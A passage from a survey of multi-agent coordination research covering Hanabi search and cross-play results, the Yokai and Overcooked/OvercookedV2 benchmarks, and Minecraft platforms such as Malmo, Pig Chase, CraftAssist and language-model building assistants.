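In the simpler version, only one player searches. It keeps a list of all the hands it might be holding. Whenever its partner moves, it removes the hands for which the blueprint would have chosen a different move. On its own turn, it simulates the rest of the game many times for each legal move, drawing its hidden cards from the list, and chooses the move with the best average result.

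Search can't make the team much worse than the blueprint. Lerer's team proved that

score with search ≥ blueprint score − 2TΔ|A| / √N,

where the scores are long-run averages, T is the maximum length of the game, Δ is the range of possible scores, |A| is the number of possible actions and N is the number of simulations per turn. Four times as many simulations halve the possible loss.

The guarantee fails if both players search independently, because each wrongly assumes that the other is following the blueprint. In the full version of SPARTA, each player therefore repeats the partner's search exactly, using the same random numbers, to find out what the partner would have done with any hand. When this would take too long, the players follow the blueprint instead.

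The best blueprint averaged 24.08 in two-player games. Search by one player raised this to 24.53, and search by both raised it to 24.61, with perfect scores in 75.5% of games. There are no reliable statistics for top human players, but experienced players told Lerer's team that the best pairs might get a perfect score in 60% to 70% of games when they aim for it.

Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021) later reported a new record with a different kind of search in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists the two-player record as 24.62 ± 0.03, which is hardly distinguishable from 24.61. Some shuffles make 25 points impossible and nobody knows the highest possible average, so it's unclear whether the average can still improve.

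The record has little bearing on play with strangers. SPARTA needs its partner's exact policy, which is a reasonable requirement for a fleet of robots from one company but not for a human partner. Lerer and colleagues left open how well search would work with an imperfect model of the partner.

### Near-perfect cross-play

Separately trained agents have since come to score almost as well with each other as they do in self-play. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) traces this progress in two-player Hanabi. Other-play, a 2020 training method that discourages arbitrary conventions, scored 24.06 in self-play and 22.07 in inter-seed cross-play, which pairs agents from training runs that differ only in their random seed. In 2026, Forkel and colleagues reached 24.48 in self-play and 24.47 in inter-seed cross-play by keeping agents' choices more random during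 training.

A gap of a hundredth of a point leaves almost no room for improvement, so this measure can no longer rank the leading methods in Hanabi. It also can't show whether they would play well with people. For example, Rainbow agents from different training runs all learned much the same convention, naming a number to mean that the newest card was playable. These agents should play well with each other, but the best of them still did badly with ACHA partners. Agreement between runs may only mean that a training method keeps producing the same convention.

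Hanabi scores still differ between methods when agents play with different partners. Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents a written guide to human conventions and paired the resulting policies with a bot that follows the same guide. The policies outscored earlier zero-shot methods with this partner, but the strongest of those methods did better in self-play and inter-seed cross-play. The AH2AC2 bots, from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), can also serve as human-like partners.

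### Yokai: moving cards and unreliable hints

Ruhdorfer and colleagues built the Yokai Learning Environment to give zero-shot methods a harder test. In Yokai, players sort face-down cards into groups of the same colour without talking. The full game has 16 cards in four colours, but most of the experiments use a two-player version with nine cards in three colours.

The cards start in a square. On each turn, a player looks at two cards in private, moves one card to a new place, and then either turns over a hint card or places one that is already face up. The cards must always stay connected along their sides. A hint card shows one or more colours, and a player places it on a card to suggest that card's colour. Nobody may look at or move the covered card again.

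Moves also carry information. Suppose Bob knows that one card is blue. Alice looks at that card and one other, then moves them together. Bob can infer that the other card is blue too, without looking at it.

Before looking at any cards, a player may declare the game over. If every colour forms a single group, the team wins and scores

S = 5 × (hints still face down) + 2 × (hints face up but not placed) + (correct hints) − (wrong hints).

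With two players and nine cards, there are four hints. When the team stops, each hint is worth 5 points if it is still face down, 2 if it is face up but not placed, and 1 if it has been placed correctly. A team that places all four correctly gets 4 points, while a team that leaves one face down and one face up and places two correctly gets 9. The theoretical maximum is 20, for a team that stops at once because the cards happened to start in the right groups. If the team stops while the colours are still scattered, it loses the game and the environment deducts points.

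Yokai poses several difficulties that Hanabi doesn't. Hanabi's hints are always true, but a Yokai hint may be ambiguous or false. Players have to keep track of cards that move around the table. They also have to judge when they jointly know enough to stop, and a player who trusts a misread signal can lose the whole game.

The table gives average scores for the two-player, nine-card game. All these agents had a memory aid that kept showing them the colour of any card they had looked at.

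| Method | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| High-randomness training (the best in Hanabi) | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief learning, at its best level in cross-play | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Coding agent with GPT-6 Astra | 7.5 | 7.3 |

Agents trained by ordinary self-play could clearly play the game, so their low cross-play score reflects a failure to coordinate. When paired with agents they had not trained with, they stopped early in 35% of games and were right only half the time. Other-play agents stopped early in 75% of games and were right in 83% of those.

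Ruhdorfer's team emphasises that the methods rank differently in Yokai than in Hanabi. In Hanabi, high-randomness training came first, off-belief learning second and other-play third. In Yokai, other-play beat both of the others. Its lead over off-belief learning is large, but its lead over high-randomness training is only 0.7 points, and the latter's average has a standard error of 0.8, so the change in first place may be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the broader conclusion that a method's rank in Hanabi doesn't predict its rank elsewhere.

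Researchers have also used Yokai to check whether inter-seed cross-play is an adequate test. Zero-shot coordination is supposed to work between teams that each write their own code for an agreed method, but researchers nearly always test one program with different seeds. For *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) made 22 versions of other-play that differed in technical details such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule. They discarded 11 that played poorly even with their own copies. The remaining agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, not a meaningful difference. Testing with different seeds therefore seems fair for other-play in Yokai. But one team wrote all the versions, and the result doesn't extend to partners who learned by another method.

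Ruhdorfer and colleagues had five people play 25 games of the nine-card version as a human comparison. The players averaged 5.7 points (standard error 0.5). They stopped early in 65% of games and were right every time. They played from memory, whereas other-play agents without the memory aid scored 0.0.

The figure is shaky, and the researchers offer it only as a rough illustration. Five people are too few to represent human players. Each pair also had a practice round and then played five games together, so the partners were no longer strangers after the first game. The agents in cross-play had no chance to get used to each other.

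Coding agents have already passed the human figure. Chirra and colleagues report that, without the memory aid, policies written by GPT-6 Astra scored 6.5 in cross-play and those written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 6.9. In the 16-card game with the memory aid, both models' policies scored 8.0 with partners from other runs, whereas agents trained by ordinary self-play had scored 0.0 even with copies of themselves.

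## Overcooked: sharing work in a kitchen

In Overcooked, two cooks move at the same time in a small kitchen that both can see in full. They have to divide the work and stay out of each other's way, whereas Hanabi players take turns and have to work out what their partner knows. Carroll and colleagues based the research version of Overcooked on a commercial video game of the same name.

### The rules

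The only objects the cooks can move are onions, dishes and soups. Dispensers provide unlimited onions and dishes. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Both cooks then get 20 points, whoever did the work. A game in the original experiments lasts 400 timesteps.

In each timestep, a cook moves up, down, left or right, stays put, or "interacts". Depending on the tile in front of the cook, interacting can mean taking an onion from a dispenser, dropping it into a pot, or leaving it on a counter for the other cook to pick up. According to the instructions for human players in *CooT* (2025), two cooks can't stand on the same tile. In Gessler and colleagues' version, they can't swap places either, so two cooks who meet head-on in a narrow passage are stuck until one backs up.

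An untrained agent acts at random and hardly ever completes a soup, so Carroll's team gave its agents small extra rewards for adding an onion to a pot, fetching a dish while a soup was cooking and picking up a finished soup. The team gradually reduced these rewards to zero during training, and test scores count only the soups the cooks serve.

In the smallest kitchen, trained pairs average about 259 points, which is 13 soups, or one every 31 timesteps. The kitchen's only pot takes 20 timesteps to cook each soup, which leaves about 11 for taking the soup out and putting the next three onions in.

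A cook could earn some of those points alone. When Carroll's team collected games between people, it discarded any that scored below its estimate of what one person could earn. For this kitchen, the estimate was roughly 220 points in 1,200 timesteps, or about 73 in a game of 400 timesteps. A trained agent would probably earn more alone than a person would, so a pair's score is better evidence of teamwork if researchers also report what the same agent earns by itself.

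Scores from different versions of the game aren't comparable. In *VS-Bench* (2025), a game lasts 50 timesteps, a soup cooks for 5, and a cook has to start the pot by hand. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) notes that the versions in use differ vastly in difficulty.

### The five standard kitchens

Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts, and most later studies use some or all of them:

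- **Cramped Room** is a tiny space with one pot. Either cook can do every job, but they easily bump into each other.
- **Asymmetric Advantages** puts the cooks in separate areas with two pots between them. Each can make soup alone, but one is closer to the onions and the other is closer to a serving counter. They do best if the first fills the pots and the second serves.
- **Coordination Ring** is a path one tile wide around a central counter. The cooks have to travel between the bottom left and top right corners, and they block each other if one goes clockwise and the other anticlockwise.
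- **Forced Coordination** has a counter that divides the room. One cook has the onions and dishes, and the other has the pots and the serving counter, so neither can serve a soup alone.
- **Counter Circuit** has a longer path around a long counter, with onions on one side and pots on the other. Cooks can carry each onion all the way round, but it's faster to pass onions across the counter.

*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* separates the kitchens that mainly test movement (Cramped Room and Coordination Ring) from those that mainly test the division of tasks (Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit). In Forced Coordination, the weaker cook limits the score because the other can't take over its job. This kitchen is also hard to learn in because the cook beside the pots can't practise until its partner hands something over, and a partner acting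 at random rarely does.

Forced Coordination is the only kitchen where an agent cannot earn points without its partner. In the other four, agents can earn points by working side by side, with little cooperation beyond avoiding collisions.

### Starting from other cooks' games

Agents from separate training runs often do badly together in Overcooked. Gessler and colleagues suspected that too little variety in training was the cause, as in the Button Game. An agent from another run may move at a slightly different pace or take a different path, leaving onions and dishes in an arrangement that did not come up in its partner's training. The partner may then stop working, even though it has learned to do every remaining step.

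To test this, the team trained two groups of ten agents for each kitchen. Agents in the first group practised with copies of themselves in the ordinary way. Those in the second group did too, but they started their practice games partway through, from situations that came up when different agents played together. Their training went as follows:

1. The researchers paired the agents with each other and recorded their games.
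2. They saved every tenth state in a shared pool, which gives about 40 states for a game of 400 timesteps.
3. Each agent practised with its own copy, starting every game from a state picked at random from the pool.
4. The researchers emptied the pool and began again with the improved agents, for ten rounds in all.

Both groups had the same total amount of training. Different agents played together only to supply starting states, and they never learned from those games. The second group therefore learned to take over kitchens that other cooks had left in unusual states, but had no direct chance to adapt to those cooks.

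The researchers then ran 500 games for every pairing within each group. The table gives average scores, and the gap is the difference between the self-play and cross-play scores, calculated before rounding.

| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Mixed starts: self-play | Mixed starts: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
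| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

### How much do unfamiliar states explain?

Gessler's team concludes that unfamiliar states, rather than incompatible conventions, cause most of the gap. Mixed starts removed 87% of the gap in Forced Coordination and 58% in Counter Circuit, but only 40% in Coordination Ring.

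The figure for Coordination Ring understates the improvement because self-play scores also rose. Some agents found a faster routine worth around 300 points. Cross-play scores rose from 96 to 198, which was only 16 points below what ordinary agents scored with their own copies. Many ordinary pairings had served almost no soup, but every pairing in the second group worked reasonably well.

Differences in skill may account for part of the remaining 71 points, since an agent with a 300-point routine may not be able to use it with a partner that never learned it. Incompatible conventions may also contribute, because going clockwise and going anticlockwise work equally well, so two agents may learn different directions. The experiment can't separate these causes from the effect of states still missing from the pool.

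The two explanations also overlap. An agent that always goes clockwise with its own copy never meets a cook coming the other way. When it plays with an anticlockwise partner, their different conventions put it in an unfamiliar state, and it can't recover because it hasn't practised doing so. More practice can help here, unlike in the Cat-Dog game, because the agent sees its partner coming and can turn round.

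A weakness of the experiment is that all ten agents trained from one pool of states, taken from games with the same partners they would face in the test, so they practised in just the situations those partners tend to create. Training from the same states may also have given them similar habits, even though they never trained together. The experiment tested agents only within each group. Pairing agents from two groups with separate pools would show how much of the improvement carries over to unfamiliar partners.

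Cross-play can also miss problems that appear as soon as a person joins in. Gessler's team tried the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. In Cramped Room, where the cross-play gap is only 2 points, these agents got stuck when a person left dishes on several counters. They stood in corners or kept picking up an onion and putting it down. This fits the explanation that agents fail in unfamiliar states.

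Carroll's team saw something similar in Asymmetric Advantages. The self-play agents used only the upper pot and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the lower one. Agents that all share this habit would show no cross-play gap.

People also follow different conventions. In a user study in Coordination Ring, Sarkar and colleagues examined the moments when different conventions required different moves. The convention learned by ordinary self-play best matched people's behaviour in only half of these moments, and no participant followed a single convention perfectly.

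Carroll's team had considered in 2019 whether agents trained with programs that imitated humans did better merely because they had seen more states. The team thought this unlikely, partly because of its results with a planning program. The planner makes a new plan at every step, so it can handle any state. Yet when paired with an imitated human, it scored far less than a planner that had a model of this partner. Much of the gap seemed to arise because the first planner's plans relied on its partner moving perfectly, while people are much slower.

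So unfamiliar states probably explain most failures between agents trained by the same method, though less clearly in Coordination Ring than elsewhere. When agents play with people, wrong expectations about the partner also matter. Gessler and colleagues criticize the original game only as a test of zero-shot coordination. They accept that it has been a challenging test of ad hoc teamwork, where partners differ more in skill and strategy.

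### OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues then redesigned the game as OvercookedV2 so that broad practice would no longer be enough. In their experiments, each cook sees only two tiles in every direction and starts in a random position.

The narrower view made little difference by itself. Agents with this view and a redesigned network that included memory did about as well in the five original kitchens as earlier agents that could see everything. In most of these kitchens the cooks share a small room, and neither knows anything important that the other can't find out.

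The designers therefore added a choice of recipes. A display on the wall shows which soup to make, and in the new coordination kitchens only one cook can get close enough to read it. The game picks one of two recipes at random, and picks again after each correct delivery. Delivering the right soup adds 20 points to the score, and delivering the wrong one subtracts 20.

Without the penalty, a cook with access to all the equipment could ignore its partner and alternate between the two soups. It would serve the right one about half the time and average 10 points a soup. The penalty reduces that average to zero.

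The cooks can't talk, but they can signal by leaving objects on counters or moving in ways their partner can see. These signals have no fixed meaning. Some kitchens also have a button that displays the recipe where the other cook can read it. Pressing it deducts 5 points.

The new layouts come in three types, each with a simpler and a harder version:

- In Grounded Coordination, one cook can reveal the recipe with the button or use a free signal.
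- In Demo Cook, one cook shows the other what to make by starting to make it.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, the cooks have to agree on a signal while they play.

Researchers can design further kitchens by typing a map as a few lines of text, with one character for each tile.

### One kitchen, step by step

The map below shows Grounded Coordination Simple, redrawn from CoGrid's *Overcooked V2*. CoGrid is a software package with its own versions of these kitchens, which its developers caution are not exact replicas.

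```
#  #  B  #  #  #  #  #
#  .  .  #  P  .  .  O
R  .  .  *  S  .  .  D
#  .  .  #  P  .  .  T
#  #  B  #  #  #  #  #
```

The dots are floor and the # signs are counters. R is the recipe display, * the button, S the soup pot, P a stack of plates, and D the serving counter. O, T and B are dispensers for onions, tomatoes and broccoli. The possible soups are made from either three onions or three tomatoes.

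Alice works in the left room and can read the display. Bob works in the right room and has everything he needs to make and serve either soup, but doesn't know which to make. Even from the tiles nearest Alice's room, he can see only as far as the button and the counters above and below it, so he never sees Alice or the display.

Suppose the display shows tomato soup. Alice can press the button, which loses the team 5 points and shows the recipe there for 10 timesteps. Bob has to be close enough to see it, and then remember it. Alice can also put broccoli on the counter above or below the button without losing points. Since neither soup contains broccoli, Bob might guess that it's a signal, but he can't know what it means unless they share a code.

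If Bob serves the tomato soup, the team gets 20 points, the game picks a new recipe, and Alice has to inform him again. With one press of the button for each soup, the team earns 20 − 5 = 15 points a soup. If Alice relies on broccoli instead, and q is the probability that Bob shares her code, a soup is worth

20q − 20(1 − q) = 40q − 20

points on average. This is more than 15 only if q is above 0.875. The threshold in the Cat-Dog game was 0.75, so Alice needs to be even surer of Bob here before she gives up the reliable option.

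Agents trained with copies of themselves avoid pressing the button, which carries a score penalty. Gessler's team saw them signal the recipe in other ways, such as by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. Unfamiliar partners then either stalled or kept serving the wrong soup. Because the recipe changes only after a correct delivery, a cook who misreads the signal may repeat the same mistake for the rest of the game.

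Unlike the one-round Cat-Dog game, the kitchen also gives Alice time to teach Bob a signal. She can press the button and put out broccoli at the same time, so that Bob learns what the broccoli stands for. Once he has learned it, she can stop pressing the button, and each soup is worth the full 20 points.

A policy that GPT-6 Astra wrote for Chirra and colleagues relies on the button but uses it sparingly. In Alice's role, it monitors the pot and presses the button when Bob needs to start a new batch or is adding the wrong ingredient. It also estimates how fast Bob works and adjusts its timing to match. In Bob's role, it keeps the recipe in memory after the display goes dark. If a new display shows that it is holding the wrong food, it can leave the food on a spare counter instead of serving it.

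### Showing a recipe and forming a code

Demo Cook kitchens have no button. In the simple version, the cook who can read the recipe has ingredients but no plates or serving counter. If this cook drops a tomato into the shared pot, the soup is started and the partner can see what to make, so the two hardly need a convention. The partner can then fetch more tomatoes, and later plate and serve the soup. In the wide version, one of GPT-6 Astra's policies can infer the recipe earlier, from the ingredient in its partner's hands.

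Giving agents extra ways to communicate can accidentally spoil this test. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes agents that can observe what their partner is paying attention to. In Demo Cook Simple, the researchers hid this information whenever it concerned anything outside the receiving agent's view, because it could have revealed the recipe.

The simple Test-Time kitchen has the same floor plan as the map above, with an ordinary counter in place of the button. Alice can't reveal the recipe or start the soup herself. However, the cooks learn when a delivery was correct, and they can use this to work out a code. Suppose Alice puts broccoli on the upper counter, Bob serves onion soup, and the delivery turns out to be wrong. Bob can conclude that the upper counter means tomato, and that the lower one probably means onion.

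Two cooks may need only one soup to agree on such a code, provided that only one of them changes codes. If Alice and Bob both respond to the mistake by reversing their codes, they will misunderstand each other again. A fixed policy can't work with every partner in this kitchen, because a partner may start with either code and may or may not be willing to change it.

The policies from Chirra's team handle this differently. In the wide version, one written by Claude Fable 5.1 leaves all the adapting to Bob. As Alice, it signals by standing on the left or the right, and never changes what each side means. As Bob, it weighs 17 possible explanations for its partner's behaviour, including that the partner isn't signalling, and updates them after each delivery.

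A GPT-6 Astra policy for the simple version adapts in both roles. As Alice, it records which ingredient Bob added after each signal and reuses the signals that worked. If Bob does nothing, it tries another signal. As Bob, if the signal changes after cooking has begun, it can treat the change as a correction and put the unwanted soup aside.

Gessler and colleagues also tested whether training from mixed starting states would solve the new kitchens. Average cross-play scores stayed below zero in all four Grounded Coordination and Test-Time kitchens, so the more varied training did not make up for the missing information. In Demo Cook Simple, however, the same training raised the score from 36 to 112. Unfamiliar states may therefore still explain much of a low score in that kitchen.

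## Minecraft: Malmo, CraftAssist and agents that use language

Minecraft players can type messages to each other, unlike the cooks in OvercookedV2, who can't talk and have to signal with broccoli. They also have much more to discuss, because they dig, farm, fight and build in a large world made of blocks. Creative mode, where materials are unlimited, has no way to win, so researchers who test teamwork in Minecraft have to decide what the task is and who judges whether the team has done it.

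### How a Malmo mission works

Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues introduced Malmo in *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation* (2016) to support research on flexible agents that learn many different tasks. Malmo calls each task a mission, and Microsoft's *How does the platform work?* lists its four parts:

- the world, including its blocks, items, weather and enemies;
- the observations that the agent receives;
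- the rewards for good and bad behaviour;
- the conditions that end the mission.

Microsoft's *Malmo Platform Tutorial* includes a mission in which an agent must cross a floor with lava in it to reach a blue block. The agent gains 100 points for touching the blue block and loses 100 for touching lava, and either one ends the mission. It also loses 1 point for each command, so shorter routes score higher.

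The agent is a separate program that sends short text commands to the game. The command "move 1" moves the agent forward at full speed, and "turn -0.5" turns it left at half speed. Experimenters can instead have the agent move one block at a time, which suits simpler learning methods.

They also choose what the agent perceives. Malmo can send it the names of the nearby blocks, such as "lava, obsidian, obsidian", or a video image with the distance to each point. According to the tutorial, the list of names is arguably cheating, because the aim is to build agents that decide from what they see. The list would also give an agent information that a human teammate has to work out from the screen.

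Comparisons between teams also need care because Minecraft's weather changes at random and affects visibility and grip. Malmo reuses worlds to save time, so one pair of agents might start in a world with a hole that the previous pair dug. Other groups have adapted the mission format, including for tests of human-machine teams in ML4AI's *Guide to developing ToMCAT missions*.

### Pig Chase: cooperate or leave

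In 2017, Microsoft ran the Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge. Microsoft's *Presenting the winners of the Project Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge* explains that the contest's game, Pig Chase, is based on the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or either can settle for a smaller prize alone. A hunter who goes after the stag without help gets nothing.

*HogRider* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules in detail. Two agents and a pig move around a small enclosure with two exits. The agents take turns to step forward, turn left or turn right. They catch the pig by leaving it no free square to move to. One agent can do this alone in a few places, such as an exit, but elsewhere it takes both.

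If the agents catch the pig, both get 25 points. An agent can instead walk to an exit, and then it gets 5 points and the other gets none. An agent loses 1 point for every step it takes. The game ends when the agents catch the pig, when one of them leaves, after 25 steps, or after about 100 seconds.

Hofmann (2018), in *MARLO AI summer school*, reduces the game to a table of payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first:

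| | Partner chases the pig | Partner leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chases the pig | 5, 5 | 0, 1 |
| Agent leaves | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players here do better by chasing together than by leaving, whereas the two drivers have two equally good conventions. An agent may still leave because it doubts its partner. The payoffs also aren't always shared, so a low team score may come from self-interest rather than poor coordination.

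The step costs make the choice harder than the table suggests. Suppose an agent is three steps from an exit and could help to corner the pig in six. Leaving is worth 5 − 3 = 2 points, and a successful chase is worth 25 − 6 = 19. If the partner doesn't help, suppose the agent wastes ten steps and finishes with −10. With p as the probability that the partner helps, chasing is worth

19p − 10(1 − p) = 29p − 10

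points on average. This is more than 2 if p is above 12/29, or about 0.41. In Hofmann's table the threshold is only 0.2, because a failed chase costs nothing. Either way, the agent needs a good estimate of what its partner will do.

### How HogRider judged its partner

HogRider, the winning entry, came from a team at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The organisers supplied its partner, one of two scripted programs. In three games out of four, this was "Focused", which always took the shortest path towards the pig. In the rest, it was "Random", which chose each move at random. HogRider was given these odds in advance but had to infer which partner it was playing with in each game.

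The standard way to infer a partner's type is Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of a type whenever the partner does something that type would be likely to do. Xiong's team found errors in about a quarter of Malmo's reports of the partner's moves, which made the rule unreliable.

Suppose the probability that the partner is Random starts at 0.25, and the partner then appears to turn left when a Focused partner would have gone straight on. A Random partner turns left a third of the time and a Focused one never would in this position, so the standard rule raises that probability to 1. A single misreported move can therefore rule out the correct partner type for the rest of the game.

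HogRider's first correction allows for errors. If wrong reports are equally likely to show any of the three moves, a left turn appears with probability

- 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.333 for a Random partner;
- 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.083 for a Focused partner.

The probability of a Random partner then rises to

(0.25 × 0.333) / (0.25 × 0.333 + 0.75 × 0.083) = 0.57.

The second correction stops any single observation from more than doubling a probability or cutting it by more than half. In this example it gives a probability of 0.46, so HogRider would need more evidence before it gave up on its partner.

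With the standard rule, HogRider identified its partner correctly 67% of the time. The first correction raised this to 75%, and both corrections together raised it to 94%. HogRider's average score rose from 2.46 to 2.75 points per step. The second-placed team averaged 2.44, so nearly all of HogRider's lead came from dealing with the false reports. Those reports are a quirk of the platform, so a contest in another game might have had a different winner.

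HogRider learned a separate policy for each type of partner and switched between them according to its estimate of the partner's type. Learning was slow because each game took several seconds. At five seconds each, 100,000 games would take about six days. HogRider's developers therefore described the game by the distances between the agents, the pig and the nearest exit, which cut the number of possible situations from about 4 million to 60,000. They also gave HogRider initial estimates based on human reasoning and trained it for around 3,000 games.

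Microsoft had announced that the best agent would be the one that played best with all other players. HogRider's victory is evidence only that it can recognise which of two known programs it is playing with. Xiong and colleagues leave partners of unknown types to future research. They also report that HogRider scored 28% more than ten doctoral students who played the game, but this comparison doesn't test how well HogRider would work with a student.

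### The three games of 2018

The organisers of the 2018 MARLÖ competition wanted agents that could cope with new tasks as well as new players. Entrants trained their agents on three games whose weather, block types, playing area and other details could vary. The organisers kept the final versions secret until after the deadline.

- Mob Chase is a version of Pig Chase for two or more agents.
- In Build Battle, two teams race to build a given block structure. An agent gains 0.2 points for placing a correct block or removing a wrong one, and loses 0.2 for the opposite.
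- In Treasure Hunt, each team has collectors, who can pick up treasure, and fighters, who deal with enemies in a dungeon. The team gains 0.25 points when its collector gets the treasure and another 0.5 when the collector reaches the exit. If anyone on the team dies, every member loses 1 point.

Treasure Hunt most clearly makes the players depend on each other, because the penalty for a single death is larger than the rewards for the treasure and the escape combined. According to *The Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in MalmÖ (MARLÖ) Competition*, entries played all three games in leagues, and those with the highest total scores moved on to the next round. The total favors entries that do well across the games, but it combines cooperation with skill against opponents, so an entry could make up for weak teamwork in one game by beating its rivals in another.

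### CraftAssist: from a chat message to a building

In *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?* (2019), Szlam, Gray and colleagues noted that Microsoft's 2017 challenge involved neither human partners nor language. They proposed an assistant that could do many simple jobs, even if players described them badly. Most jobs in Minecraft are easy to script once the goal is clear. For example, a standard path-finding program can walk a bot to a house, but the bot first has to know which house the player means.

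The CraftAssist bot joins a game like any other player and takes requests through the chat. Gray and colleagues illustrate how it works with the command "go to the blue house". A building request, such as "build a tower next to the blue house", would go through the same stages:

1. The bot checks the message for obscenities and passes it to a parser, a neural network that turns English into a structured command. This command would contain the action "build", the object "tower" and a location next to something that is called "house" and is blue.
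2. The parser works from the text alone and can't tell whether a blue house exists. Another part of the program searches the bot's memory, a database of objects with their positions and descriptions.
3. If the search finds the house, the program works out coordinates beside it. If it isn't clear which object the player means, the bot can ask and wait for an answer.
4. The program creates a Build task from the coordinates and a blueprint, which gives the type and relative position of each block in the tower. It puts this task on a stack.
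5. If the bot is too far away to place blocks, the Build task puts a Move task on top of the stack. The bot always works on the top task, so it walks to the site first.
6. Once the bot arrives, the Move task comes off the stack and the bot builds the tower.

A stack suits the bot's tasks better than a queue because players change their minds. If the player calls the bot away while it is building a tower, the new task goes on top of the stack and the bot returns to the tower afterwards. The player can also tell the bot to undo its last task.

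To record a "blue house" in its memory, the bot treats any connected group of blocks that don't occur naturally as one object, and takes the object's colour from its most common blocks. The name "house" can come from a player who has told the bot "that object is a house", so players teach the bot some of the vocabulary it needs to follow their later requests.

Gray's team acknowledges that the design has drawbacks. A mistake in parsing carries through to the finished building. The bot can also do only what its structured commands can express, and each new ability usually requires new code and new training examples. Most of the existing examples are computer-generated. The team released about 800,000 of these, along with some 28,000 requests that paid workers had reworded or made up and 708 from people playing with the bot.

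### Why CraftAssist has no reward

CraftAssist doesn't score its bot because no simple rule could measure what its designers wanted. Although a program can easily count blocks, it would struggle to tell whether a tower is the one the player had in mind. Szlam and colleagues also hoped the assistant's mistakes would be amusing.

Szlam's team also preferred conversation to rewards because it might teach an agent faster. In one of their imagined dialogues, a player sends the assistant to "that tower with the gargoyles". The assistant doesn't know the word, but it can see only one tower, so it goes there. It then asks what a gargoyle is, and the player explains that it's the monster on top. An agent that learned only from rewards might need many such trips to learn the same thing. In 2019, the team called this level of dialogue science fiction.

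Gray and colleagues do see a use for rewards after the bot has interpreted a request. An agent could learn to carry out a structured command by earning points for completing it. But those points would measure only how well the agent followed the parser's interpretation. If the parser picked the wrong house from a request to build a tower beside one, the agent would still get full points for building the tower there.

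Letting players judge avoids this mistake but makes two assistants hard to compare. A player who asks for a dirt wall will probably be easier to satisfy than one who asks for a cathedral, and players often simplify their requests once they learn what a bot can do. A fair comparison would need the same people, or very similar groups, to give both assistants the same jobs. Gray's team gives no overall success rate for its bot for later researchers to try to beat.

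### Language models with human players

Microsoft and Facebook supported a later contest, IGLU ("interactive grounded language understanding"), where "grounded" means that the words refer to things in the game world. *CraftAssist* had left evaluation to players in general, while *NeurIPS 2021 Competition IGLU* (2021) planned a final evaluation with people in the loop. Microsoft offered computing power, a budget for recording games between people, and a formal consent process. Facebook offered tools for collecting data through paid online workers. A contest needs much more support when it uses a person instead of a scripted partner like HogRider's.

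Language models now do much of the work that CraftAssist divided between its parser and hand-written programs. In *Talking-to-Build*, 30 people used two interfaces, one with fixed commands and one in which they could write to OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo in ordinary language. With each interface, each person did three simple tasks, such as placing a torch or changing the weather, and three complex ones, such as building a castle or a garden.

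The model first summarised the request and split it into steps, then wrote game commands and checked them. If a command was invalid, the system prompted the model to try again, up to five times. Players rated their experience and the system's usability on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Average rating | Fixed commands | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Game experience, all tasks | 3.00 | 3.36 |
| Usability, simple tasks | 2.58 | 3.12 |
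| Usability, complex tasks | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Usability, all tasks | 2.52 | 2.85 |

The improvement in game experience was statistically significant, but the overall improvement in usability was not (p = 0.08). On complex tasks, players rated the language model as hardly more usable than fixed commands. Yet when they ranked the combinations of interface and task at the end, their top choice was the language model with complex tasks. Several liked being able to ask for anything, even though they didn't always get what they asked for.

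*Talking-to-Build* concludes that the language model also improved players' performance, but the evidence for this is weak. The study didn't measure how many tasks people completed correctly. It logged 12.3 player commands per session with the language model and 8.7 without it. Players may have issued more commands because they were more engaged or because they had to repeat themselves, and some did report delays and repeated attempts.

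One player asked for a "puppy robot", which Minecraft doesn't have. The model produced a tame wolf and named it Puppy Robot. Some players would be delighted with this and others would count it as a failure, so an automatic check would have trouble scoring it. The study also tested little shared work. The model had to understand the player, but its commands could fill a whole area with stone at once, so it seldom had to work alongside them.

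*MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave the agent more physical work. The researchers based its 44 tasks on requests that experienced players made while playing, including fetching a pickaxe, baking bread and building a sand pyramid. The agent couldn't teleport, create items from nothing or search distant parts of the map. It could still read the blocks in the area the game had loaded around it, which the researchers use as a rough substitute for what a player could see.

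The agent splits each request into a few subtasks and may ask one question if it lacks a necessary detail. If a player wants 20 oak logs, for instance, it can ask whether there are oak trees nearby. When the player answers "within 10 blocks", the agent reduces its search radius from 100 blocks to 10 and saves the answer for later. It also saves places players have named, such as "weapon_storage".

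After each subtask, the system compares the agent's position, inventory and nearby blocks with what they were before. An AI model uses this comparison and the recent chat to decide whether the subtask succeeded. This gives later studies a common procedure for judging success, which CraftAssist lacked, but the model can make mistakes.

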